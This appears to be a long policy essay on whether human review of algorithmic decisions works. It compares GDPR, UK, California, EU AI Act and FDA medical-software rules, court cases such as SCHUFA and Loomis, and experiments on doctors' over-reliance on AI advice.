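Outside medicine, the best-known human-review test is in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 protects people from decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents, but they require safeguards, including a right to human intervention.

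Under guidelines that European data protection regulators finalized in 2018, a bank cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee click "approve" on every computer decision. The guidelines require meaningful oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

A decision split between two organizations is a harder case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general description of its method but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

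The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument in December 2023. It held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise there would be a gap in protection, because the lender would not know how the agency had calculated the score, and the agency would have no duty to explain it.

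"Draws strongly" resembles "rely primarily" in the US exemption, but the Court considered how lenders used the score, regardless of what SCHUFA intended. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. That is good but not conclusive evidence of reliance, because a careful lender that examined each application and found that low scorers were bad risks would have a similar refusal rate.

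The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells hospitals a score for deciding which patients get a scarce treatment. If doctors nearly always followed the score, the company might be making automated decisions under EU law, even if it instructed them on the label to use their own judgment. But the case was about loans, and a court might find that doctors are more independent than loan officers because they examine their patients.

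### Explaining a decision without handing over the algorithm

The Court decided another credit-scoring case in February 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The GDPR entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the Court had to decide what that means.

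It held that the company must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The company might comply by telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If it claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

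In the terms used for medical software, the Court treated the logic, rather than the computation, as the "basis" of a decision. The Court also seems to require a faithful explanation, since a plausible argument that the scoring system never used would not describe what the system actually applied. The FDA's guidance contains no such requirement. The Court's suggestion about changing the data is practical even for an opaque model. For instance, the company could tell the customer that she would have passed with two fewer missed payments. She would then know something true about the model but have no reason to think it is right.

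The Court's rule helps the person affected by a decision judge whether to contest it. A doctor reviewing a recommendation needs enough information to catch errors before anyone is harmed, which often requires more evidence.

### How Britain and California define human involvement

The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the country's version of Article 22 of the GDPR. A decision now counts as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling (the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics). Ministers can make regulations stating that particular kinds of involvement do or do not count as meaningful.

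The Act allows fully automated decisions in more cases than before, provided that the organization informs people and lets them contest the result and obtain human intervention. It keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, including health data. What counts as "meaningful" human involvement therefore matters most in fields such as medicine, where a decision made without it would usually require the patient's explicit consent or a specific legal basis.

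California's privacy regulator gave a fuller definition in rules that took effect in January 2026. The rules cover technology that replaces human decision-making, or substantially replaces it, in significant decisions about matters such as loans, housing, jobs and health care. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply, with duties that include notifying people and, in many cases, letting them opt out. A business avoids these duties if a human is involved in the decision, which requires a person who:

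- knows how to interpret and use the technology's output;
- reviews and analyzes the output and any other relevant information;
- has the authority to make or change the decision on the strength of that analysis.

California's test is the clearest of these. It covers three of the conditions for an independent review (competence, evidence and authority) and requires the review to take place. It does not mention how long the review should take, or whether the reviewer sees the output before forming her own view. An employee who glanced at a score and a file for 20 seconds could claim to have analyzed both, and the business would have little incentive to check. The rules also apply less widely in medicine, because California's privacy law exempts much of the patient information that health privacy laws already protect.

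The definition also does not require the business to disclose the model's logic to the reviewer. She must know how to interpret a score, but she could learn that in a training session on what high and low scores mean. An opaque model can therefore pass this test much more easily than it can pass Australia's.

### An exemption and a duty in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses human review in two ways. Article 6(3) can exempt a system from the rules for "high-risk" AI, and Article 14 requires human oversight of systems still subject to those rules.

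Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act exempts some systems from high-risk status even when they have a listed sensitive use, such as hiring, credit scoring or emergency patient triage. An exempt system must pose no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. It must also do one of four limited jobs: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work that a human has finished, detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, or prepare for an assessment. The article explicitly refers to human review only for the pattern-detecting job, where the system must not replace or influence a completed human assessment without "proper human review".

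The Article 6(3) exemption is much narrower than the American one. A program that recommends a drug is meant to influence the doctor's decision, so the doctor's ability to check its reasons would not help it qualify. Systems that profile people are always high-risk, and under EU law profiling includes using personal data to predict someone's health. The exemption also does not apply to AI that is high-risk because it is a medical device requiring outside assessment. Most AI that recommends treatments to doctors would therefore be ineligible on several grounds.

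Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the provider must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Providing for human oversight does not exempt the provider from the Act's requirements for testing, documentation and risk management.

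Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require anyone to measure whether overseers catch errors. A provider could satisfy much of it with a good interface, a warning about automation bias and a button for overriding the system. But even if overseers miss most errors, the Act's other duties give patients some protection.

As adopted, the Act applied the high-risk duties to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. It also proposed that providers relying on Article 6(3) no longer have to register their systems in a public database, though they would still have to document their reasoning. Developers can confirm which dates apply in the current consolidated text.

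### Denying insurance claims in 1.2 seconds

In March 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, barely reviewed claims that a system had flagged for denial. The system compared the diagnosis on a claim with a list of tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for it. When they did not match, it passed the claim to a company doctor to deny. According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former company doctor described approving the denials in batches of 50 without opening the patients' files.

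At that speed, all 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. If a proper check took five minutes, checking them all would have taken 25,000 hours.

Cigna disputed the account. It argued that the system sped up payment for common, inexpensive tests, that it simply matched codes rather than using AI, and that the denials came after patients had received the care. The average time per case can also mislead when doctors sign in batches, because a doctor may have thought carefully about the rule behind a whole batch. Even then, the doctor would not have reviewed the individual patient, who might have had a good reason for an unusual test.

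The case is more instructive because the system was so simple. Its logic was a list of codes that any doctor could have understood, and the doctors had the training and formal authority to reject its suggestions. They could have met almost any test based on competence, authority and access to the basis for a recommendation. But the insurer's own time records showed that they were not actually reviewing the suggestions, a failure that only a requirement like California's would address.

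California later passed a law for health insurers, in force since January 2025. It prohibits them from letting AI deny care on grounds of medical necessity and requires a licensed professional competent in the clinical issue to decide. That professional can still sign a denial after only a few seconds of review.

### A secret risk score in sentencing

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided whether a judge could consider a risk score at sentencing when neither the judge nor the defendant could see how it was calculated. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, both charges connected with a drive-by shooting. The sentencing judge mentioned his high scores on COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending, and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that using the scores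 violated his right to due process because the developer kept its method a trade secret, which prevented him from challenging their accuracy.

The court allowed the use of COMPAS, with limits. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or treat it as the determining factor in the sentence. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports containing the score must also carry warnings, including that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups rather than individuals, that nobody had yet validated the program on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised questions about its treatment of minority offenders.

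The court thought it important that Loomis could check the inputs, since he had answered many of the questions himself and the rest came from public records. He could correct a wrong entry about his criminal history but could not find out how much it had counted. A doctor using an opaque program that lists its inputs can likewise check them but cannot find out how much each one counted.

The requirement for independent reasons is a version of the justification reading of "rely primarily" and has the same weakness, since a judge can easily find respectable reasons after seeing the score. The sentencing judge later stated that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. He may well have been right, but he could not reliably tell how much it had affected him. The warnings do little about this because they encourage skepticism without giving a judge any way to assess whether a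 particular defendant's score is too high. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, complained that the court itself had a limited understanding of COMPAS.

### Do oversight rules make bad algorithms acceptable?

Ben Green argues that such rules can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from various countries. They restrict fully automated decisions, require that officials keep discretion to override an algorithm, or require that officials' involvement be meaningful. He then compared the policies with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies require. They defer to bad advice, override good advice and cannot reliably judge an algorithm's accuracy, and explanations often do not help.

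Green also argues that these policies legitimize flawed algorithms. An agency can adopt a tool too inaccurate or unfair to use alone by promising that an official will check it, and the promise makes further scrutiny seem unnecessary. When the tool causes harm, the official gets the blame, although the agency and the vendor made the important choices. *Loomis* fits this argument well. The court permitted the use of a score because the judge retained discretion, and it would probably not have allowed the score to set a sentence by itself.

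Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and show by experiment that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review the evidence and approve or reject the plan.

One reply is that human reviewers sometimes catch errors, particularly when they have information that the software lacks. Under Green's proposal, an agency could still keep human oversight wherever it had evidence that the oversight worked. Green and defenders of oversight rules disagree mainly about what to do without such evidence. The defenders would keep a human reviewer as a precaution, while Green would hold off on using the algorithm.

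Another reply is that reviewers have purposes besides accuracy. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that a person may be there to give reasons, treat someone with dignity, take responsibility or slow a process down. A patient whose insurer refuses a scan may want a doctor to hear her case even if the doctor is no more accurate than the computer. Crootof, Kaminski and Price agree with Green that lawmakers often add a human without working out what that person should do, and they want laws to define the person's role and provide the means to perform it.

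That defense is persuasive for the GDPR, which exists partly to protect people's ability to contest decisions about themselves. It is much less persuasive for the US exemption, because Congress expected professionals to prevent harm from wrong recommendations. A doctor who treats her patient with dignity but accepts a wrong dose has not prevented that harm. Green's objection is also weaker against Article 14 of the AI Act, which adds oversight to other safeguards, than against laws that remove safeguards because a human is present. He wrote about governments, but his reasoning applies to doctors as well as officials.

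### The tests compared

The table treats a requirement as present only if the law or the official guidance on it states one.

| Test | Effect of passing | Access to the basis | Competence | Authority to disagree | Actual review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US exemption | Not a device | Yes, as the developer's intent | Health professional | Not stated | No |
| Australian exemption | No registration, but other duties remain | Yes, and verifiable | Health professional | Software must not override her | No |
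| Canadian exclusion | Not a device | No | No, patients can be users | Professional's judgment not replaced | No |
| UK device guidance | May not be a device | Raw data | Health professional | Not stated | Yes, of raw data |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Not a "solely" automated decision | All relevant data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| UK 2025 Act | Same as GDPR | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | "Meaningful" involvement |
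| California privacy rules | Outside the automated-decision rules | Output and other relevant information | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 6(3) | Not high-risk | No | No | No | Only for pattern-detecting tools |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | None, oversight is an added duty | Enough to interpret the output | Yes | Yes | Oversight, with no measure of success |
| *State v. Loomis* | Judge may consider a secret score | Inputs only | Judge | Yes | Judge must give independent reasons |

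## Can professional review replace regulatory review?

Australia and the EU keep other safeguards in place when they rely on a human to check a computer's output, but Congress kept fewer. If decision support software meets the four conditions, the FDA does not review it before sale. The exemption therefore makes sense only if a professional's review can do roughly what the FDA's review would have done.

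### The argument behind the exemption

Congress never set out its reasoning in full, but the exemption appears to depend on six claims:

1. The developer discloses the basis of each recommendation.
2. Professionals can assess that basis.
3. They do assess it.
4. Their assessment catches the dangerous errors.
5. They act on what they catch.
6. Premarket review would therefore prevent too little additional harm to justify its cost.

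Professionals stop a wrong recommendation only if the first five claims all hold for it. If each claim holds 90% of the time when the earlier ones do, professionals stop 59% of wrong recommendations. The statute does little to prevent the failures. A developer must intend professionals to be able to review the basis for a recommendation, which covers disclosure and perhaps ability. The statute leaves the rest to professionals and their employers.

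### Guideline software

The argument is fairly strong for software that matches patients to a guideline. For example, the doctor of the 72-year-old man with atrial fibrillation can see the whole basis for the program's stroke risk score and recalculate it. Doing so will catch most dangerous errors, because they usually come from a wrong entry in his record or from something about him that the guideline doesn't cover. If she overrides the program because of a wrong entry, she can point to that entry to defend her decision.

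It is less certain that she will check. Cigna's doctors didn't, even with a simple list of codes. But premarket review wouldn't make her check. For this program, FDA reviewers would mainly confirm that the programmers had translated the guideline correctly, and a few careful users can find a programming mistake that affects everyone.

### An opaque model

The developer of the neural network that gave the same man the same advice can also disclose enough to satisfy the FDA, at least on the agency's current reading. But the doctor can't see how the network weighed its inputs, so she will miss an error in the weighting unless the recommendation conflicts with her own opinion. Even then she has less to act on, because she has only her judgment to set against the developer's figure of 92% agreement with specialists.

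More careful users would not help much, because each sees too few patients. Suppose the network is wrong for 2% of patients in general but for 10% of those with kidney disease. A doctor who treats 20 patients with kidney disease in a year will see two errors on average. Even if she recognized both, she could not conclude much, because about one doctor in 17 would see two or more errors if the true rate were 2%. A test on 2,000 patients with kidney disease would find about 200 errors instead of 40, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

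A regulator can demand such a test before sale, but it cannot know that this particular man had a bleeding ulcer treated at another hospital last year. Doctors are good at finding facts about one patient, and premarket review is better at finding errors that recur across many, so each is a poor substitute for the other when the model is opaque. When software applies a guideline, the guideline's authors and readers have already done much of the searching for recurring errors, so patients lose little if the FDA doesn't review the software.

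### Textbooks, consultants and state medical boards

Defenders of the exemption can point out that doctors act every day on advice that no regulator has reviewed, including textbooks, journal articles and colleagues' suggestions. Doctors learn to judge such advice during their training. It would be odd to let a doctor read a guideline on paper but require FDA review of a program that shows her the relevant page.

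That is convincing for guideline software, but an opaque model is more like a specialist. A family doctor who refers a patient to a heart specialist usually follows the specialist's advice without being able to redo the reasoning. However, the specialist has already passed exams, holds a license and works among colleagues who may notice bad results. The family doctor can also phone and ask what would change the advice. The comparison supports relying on an opaque model once someone has tested it, which is close to an argument for premarket review. A flawed model can also harm more people than a poor specialist because it can affect patients at every hospital that installs it.

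Defenders of the exemption can also point to the states, which license and discipline doctors and whose courts hear most malpractice claims. Congress has generally kept the FDA out of medical practice, and deciding how much to rely on software is arguably part of that practice. This is a good reason for the agency not to supervise individual decisions, but a weaker reason to leave the software unregulated, because medical boards have no power over its developer. Boards also mostly respond to complaints about individual doctors, so they would be unlikely to notice that one program had misled doctors in 30 hospitals.

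### When delay does more harm than review prevents

Regulation can also harm patients by keeping good software from them. The FDA aims to decide most 510(k) submissions within 90 days, but those 90 days exclude the time a company spends gathering evidence and answering questions.

Suppose a program would prevent 200 serious injuries a year and regulatory review would delay it by nine months. The delay would allow 150 injuries that the program would have prevented. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance of a hidden flaw, which review would find and which would otherwise injure 100 patients a month. Skipping review would then cause an average of 10 injuries for every month that the flaw would go unnoticed. Patients would be better off without review only if doctors would discover the flaw within 15 months.

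Doctors would probably find a flaw in guideline software well before then. They could take much longer to find one in an opaque model, particularly because exempt software is outside the FDA's usual system for reporting harm from devices.

### Gottlieb's criticism of the 2022 guidance

Scott Gottlieb (2025), who led the FDA from 2017 to 2019, makes a version of the argument about delay in *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine*. He objects that under the stricter guidance the agency issued in 2022, AI software could be classified as a device merely because it combines information from several sources and doctors cannot see exactly how it reached its conclusions. It could also be classified as one because it is so capable that clinicians will probably accept its analysis in full.

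In his view, AI will be most valuable inside electronic health records, where it can draw on everything known about a patient. Many developers of these record systems had already limited their software to avoid regulation. Hospitals could buy the missing functions as separate, regulated products, which he thinks was manageable for narrow jobs such as analyzing images. A model that needs the whole record is harder to sell separately, so he fears developers will leave it out.

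He supports this with the trial by Goh and colleagues, in which GPT-4 outscored the doctors but hardly helped them. He blames the result partly on doctors having to use GPT-4 outside the patient record. That is plausible, but the trial did not compare this with using it inside the record. Closer integration could also lead doctors to follow more of the software's wrong suggestions.

Gottlieb also warns that adding AI could turn an entire records system into a device. This seems overstated. Section 520(o) applies to individual software functions, and Congress told the FDA not to regulate an exempt function as a device just because another function in the same product is a device.

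He proposes returning to the policies of 2017 to 2019 and judging software by how it presents its analysis to doctors, regardless of how they use that analysis. But the FDA's 2017 draft guidance, issued while he was commissioner, would have been stricter on opaque models than the current guidance is.

The rest of Gottlieb's plan is more promising. Companies could sell these AI tools without premarket review if the tools met FDA criteria for design and validation, and the agency would then use evidence from practice to confirm that they improved decisions. Exempt software currently faces neither requirement. The plan would therefore replace premarket review with lighter regulation, and it does not depend on doctors catching every error alone.

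### Is explainability the wrong condition?

Other critics think Congress should not have asked for an understandable basis. The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine does not generally demand explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some 70 years before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without a settled account of how it works, because experience and trials have shown that both drugs help. London adds that medical theories about causes are often incomplete or wrong, so a well-tested opaque model can deserve more trust than a less accurate one with a satisfying explanation.

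Explanations have misled doctors before. In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often precede sudden death. A large trial then found that two of the drugs suppressed the irregular beats but increased deaths.

Doctors can use a drug with an unknown mechanism because its manufacturer had to run trials, but exempt software faces no such requirement. London was asking when doctors should trust a model, while Congress had to decide when a developer may skip the FDA. For that decision, it is reasonable to ask what will replace the missing tests. If Congress dropped the independent-review criterion without replacing it, doctors could be using models whose recommendations had neither an understandable basis nor a trial to support them. Babic and colleagues, who share London's doubts about explanations, therefore suggest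 that regulators consider requiring clinical trials for more AI products.

However, regulation would not always lead to these trials. Most AI devices have reached the market through 510(k) clearance, often based on tests with stored patient data. Such tests would not have exposed the asthma rule in the pneumonia models. A trial in which hospitals acted on the predictions would have exposed the rule, but patients might have died during the trial.

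Drugs also stay the same, while a developer can update a model every month, so a trial of one version is weaker evidence about the next. London's argument is a good one for models that have been tested in use and continue to be tested, but it doesn't support exempting an untested model.

### What the exemption rewards

Suppose a company has two programs that recommend blood thinners. One is a readable score that is right for 85% of patients, and the other is an opaque model that is right for 90%. If the FDA read the criterion strictly, the company could sell the score at once but would need the agency's permission to sell the model. It might well choose the score, and 50 more patients in every 1,000 would then get a wrong recommendation than with the model. The incentive to choose a readable program is harmless, and probably useful, where it is about as accurate as an opaque one, as in the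 pneumonia study.

The FDA's looser current reading reduces that problem but creates another. A developer that discloses its inputs, data and test results may qualify for the exemption even if doctors can't use the information to find errors. Spending another million dollars to make its model easier to check brings the developer no legal benefit. Measuring how often doctors catch the model's mistakes is also risky, because a bad result could become evidence of what the developer really intends.

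Companies also choose what to build with the rules in mind. MedTech Dive quotes the lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman describing most generative AI tools on the market as "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by handling administrative work or following up on established guidelines. By fall 2026 the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI.

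This caution helps patients if it keeps companies to safer tasks, but hurts them if it makes companies hold back products that would do more good. Some companies may also be describing risky products in ways that avoid the rules. Nobody keeps a list of exempt products, so it is hard to know how often each of these happens.

### A public registry

A 2026 proposal in *The Lancet Digital Health* calls for a public registry. If developers had to list exempt software in it, the FDA would at least know which products claim the exemption, as the Australian regulator already does. Hospitals could compare similar products before buying, and researchers could choose some to test. A public entry would also make it harder for a developer to describe its product one way to regulators and another to customers.

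Registration costs much less than premarket review and need not delay a product. But unless someone checks the entries, a registry only collects what developers say. As with ONC's model cards, the registry's main readers would probably be hospital purchasing committees, regulators and researchers rather than doctors. These groups are also best placed to find errors that recur across many patients.

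### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, an August 2026 discussion paper, focuses on what software does and how well it does it. The agency doubts that its usual methods suit generative AI. Regulators have traditionally expected developers to test software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that the FDA thinks the range of both "may be too large for such testing to be practical". A doctor who sees a few dozen outputs can learn even less about such a model than developers can from that testing.

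The FDA would first grade each function by how independently it acts and how serious the consequences of an error would be. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels of activity: the software may give information without directing anyone, direct someone to take an action, act under a health professional's supervision, or act alone. According to MedTech Dive, a score that predicts a future cardiovascular event would be at the lowest level. Software that acts alone to prescribe antibiotics for strep throat or to start clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke would be at the highest, though the FDA recognizes that these two functions could carry different risks.

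Lenz explains that this scale treats harm as more likely when software is more autonomous, because people oversee it less. That is a sensible general rule. But the scale would rate supervised software as less likely to cause harm whether or not the supervisor catches its mistakes, so it depends on some of the same claims about human review as the exemption.

The agency would then assess competence, roughly as medical authorities assess doctors. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) describes an exam on clinical knowledge, analytic capabilities, safety behaviors, communication, and how well performance carries over to other settings and patients. Tests closer to practice would follow, in which developers might run the software on past patients' data, try it with actors playing patients, or run it silently alongside normal care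 and compare its output with what the doctors did.

The FDA has not settled how well AI devices must perform. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) quotes two possible standards, the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians and the performance of "a median clinician in practice". The median is a modest standard for software that specialists will use, since a doctor who is better than the median could make worse decisions by deferring to the software. The agency also raises the possibility of testing the clinician and the software as a team. Of everything in the paper, this comes closest to testing the exemption's assumptions, because it could show whether professionals catch the software's errors.

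Many developers build their products on another company's model and know little about how it works. The FDA suggests that the makers of these models could voluntarily file information about them, and MedTech Dive reports that the agency would keep it confidential. Professional review cannot easily match this, because companies are unlikely to share their confidential information with every doctor who uses the product.

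### Responses to the paper

The FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a device before sale in return for closer monitoring afterward. Lenz points out that the agency has offered similar trades in earlier guidance but has been reluctant to make them in practice. The monitoring could also be hard to secure. Healthcare Dive reported that in an earlier FDA consultation on AI devices, industry groups opposed universal requirements for monitoring after sale, while medical groups said manufacturers should be responsible for reporting. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products continue to work well, but "that's not always happening".

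If the FDA relaxed its review before sale and the monitoring turned out to be weak, regulated software would become more like exempt software, with doctors as the main protection against errors.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) supports grading risk along two dimensions but worries about sharp boundaries between the grades. If a small difference in how a company describes its product led to much heavier duties, companies would design around the boundary and pay less attention to the actual risk. The exemption already creates an even sharper boundary, since software on one side may need FDA review and software on the other needs none.

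The Chamber also objects to the word "competency", because it implies that software has a general ability like a doctor's. It wants developers to show which tasks a product performs reliably and where it fails. This correction is useful because a human specialist who passes a hard exam can usually be trusted with easier questions in the same field, but a model that passes may still get some of the easier ones wrong. The Chamber adds that the grading should account for whether a person reviews the output before it reaches the patient, and for that person's qualifications. Accounting for how many errors the reviewer catches would be better still.

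In *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*, Pennic (2026) reports that the advocacy arm of the American Telemedicine Association wants the FDA to compare AI with the care patients would get without it, which in some rural areas means a six-month wait or no care at all. This is a fair point about software that patients use alone. It applies less directly to decision support, because a health professional is already there. The realistic comparison is between that professional with the software and without it. For a nurse in a remote clinic, even imperfect advice might be a large improvement.

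Companies and doctors disagreed over how to regulate generative AI well before the paper appeared. In comments after an FDA meeting in November 2024, the device makers' lobby AdvaMed argued that the agency's existing powers were sufficient, and the American College of Radiology replied that the FDA's routes to market needed updating (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*).

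The FDA describes the discussion paper as neither draft nor final guidance and leaves open whether it has the legal authority to do what the paper discusses. Lawyers at Covington think formal policy could be months or years away. Their *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but did not issue the key guidance until years later.

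They also complain that the FDA does not say which generative AI software counts as a device. This omission matters because the paper covers only devices. Software that meets the four conditions would face no grading, exam or monitoring even if the FDA adopted every idea in the paper. A demanding new system for devices would also make the exemption more valuable, so more developers would probably try to qualify their products for it.

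## How to make human review genuine and test it

A developer can qualify for the exemption even if nobody reads its disclosures, or if doctors read them carefully but catch no more errors. Testing whether review protects patients requires measuring what reviewers do when a recommendation is wrong. The European Union's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), warns that adding a human to an automated decision does not by itself improve outcomes, and that oversight works only if organizations structure it carefully.

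### A working definition

Review is genuine if, under normal working conditions, professionals reject wrong recommendations much more often than right ones. A doctor who accepts every recommendation, or who rejects a tenth of them at random, does not meet this definition.

In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were roughly eight to twelve times as likely to reject a wrong diagnosis as a right one. Those who saw a list of five diagnoses with faulty explanations rejected 20% of the wrong first choices and 25% of the right ones, which is no better than rejecting at random.

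The more accurate the software, the more selective reviewers must be about which recommendations they reject if they are to prevent more errors than they introduce. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) suggests that oversight could count as successful if the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or if they at least do no worse than the person alone. The exemption needs the first standard, since Congress relied on professionals to make the software safer than it would be without them. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) similarly describes oversight as effective when it reliably reduces the risks of using AI.

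The definition includes working conditions because people often depart from the official procedure. In German breast screening, some radiologists used the program with AI to read all the mammograms it had labeled normal, then read the rest in a program without AI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that one reason was that their joint meetings about suspicious cases ran more smoothly when everyone had used the same program. A laboratory test of the planned procedure would have missed this. According to *MDEF-AI*, a 2026 framework for evaluating decision support, two equally accurate systems can lead to very different results for patients, depending on how clinicians use them.

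Doctors could meet the definition using only their own knowledge, so a test meant to support the exemption also needs a comparison group of doctors who do not see the basis for the recommendations.

### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

Two recent trials give little support to the idea that a doctor is less likely to anchor on the software's answer if she commits to her own before seeing it.

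Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 American doctors difficult written cases and a version of GPT-4 designed to compare its assessment with theirs. The average score without AI was 75%. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who first recorded their own scored 82%, but this difference could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher. The trial did not deliberately introduce errors into the AI's advice, so it is better evidence of how doctors use good advice than of whether they resist bad advice.

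Schlicker and colleagues tested the effect of bad advice by asking 48 participants, from final-year medical students to experienced doctors, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from a simulated AI. The AI was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, and its accuracy then fell to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. Half the participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's.

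In the last ten recordings, the AI was always wrong, and participants were right 58% of the time. Since there were only two possible answers, they must have followed the AI in the other 42% of cases. Those who had judged first followed it in 48% of cases, compared with 35% for the others, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterward, without being asked, that the AI had become less reliable.

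Self-doubt may explain part of this. The researchers had told participants that the AI was 96% accurate in validation. As the AI got worse, participants who judged first became less confident in their initial answers, although those answers were about as accurate as before. They seem to have taken disagreement with the AI as a sign that they were wrong.

The order can also affect the AI. Everett and colleagues instructed the AI to analyze the case independently first, but they noticed that when it had already received the doctor's answer, its analysis seemed to follow that answer. A developer can prevent this by storing the software's recommendation before the doctor enters hers.

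Recording a first judgment is still useful for measuring the software's influence. Among the doctors who answered first in the trial by Everett and colleagues, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's opinion and fell in 12. A hospital could collect the same figures. The extra step took about a minute to a minute and a half per case in the trial, which would add at least an hour to the day of a doctor who sees 60 recommendations. Asking for her own answer in a random tenth of cases would add six to nine minutes.

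### Prompts that force reflection

Checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" make doctors reconsider their first impressions. Software designers have borrowed the idea, and Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions of it on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time suggested a swap and explained it. In one version participants had to decide before seeing the suggestion, in another they had to wait 30 seconds for it, and in the third they had to click to see it.

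| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with a forcing prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The prompts helped considerably when the AI was wrong, though people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Overall, the prompts made almost no difference. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, these averages imply that when the suggestion was correct, people found the right ingredient about 67% of the time with a prompt and 72% without one. The prompts apparently made people more skeptical of good advice as well as bad, which *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* also gives as a drawback of the method.

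People also tended to like and trust a design less if they performed better with it when the AI's suggestions were wrong. The prompts most helped people who enjoy demanding mental work, so the reviewers who most need them may benefit least. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, warns that too much interruption can increase mental load and worsen performance. A doctor who sees the same prompt 60 times a day will probably learn to click through it. Developers would do better to save prompts for recommendations that could cause serious harm.

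### Making errors easier to see

Vasconcelos and her coauthors, who explain over-reliance as a choice about effort, also tested ways to make an AI's suggestions easier to check. In five experiments, 731 people had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time. Drawing its route on the maze reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which were hard to solve alone, but not in small and medium ones. Writing the route out as "left, up, right" did not help, because following the directions took too much effort.

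When the AI's route was wrong, it passed through a wall. One version of the display colored the route blue from that point on, and none of the 15 people who saw this version followed the AI's wrong answers. This result is less useful than it looks, because the software has to detect where the route fails in order to color it, and software that could do that could have corrected its answer.

Medical software can sometimes run a partial check of this kind. A separate rule could compare a proposed dose with the patient's latest kidney result and highlight any conflict, even if the model that proposed the dose is opaque. Reviewing the result takes the pharmacist a few seconds. However, the check catches only the errors that someone thought to write a rule for, and the pharmacist may assume that nothing is wrong when nothing is highlighted.

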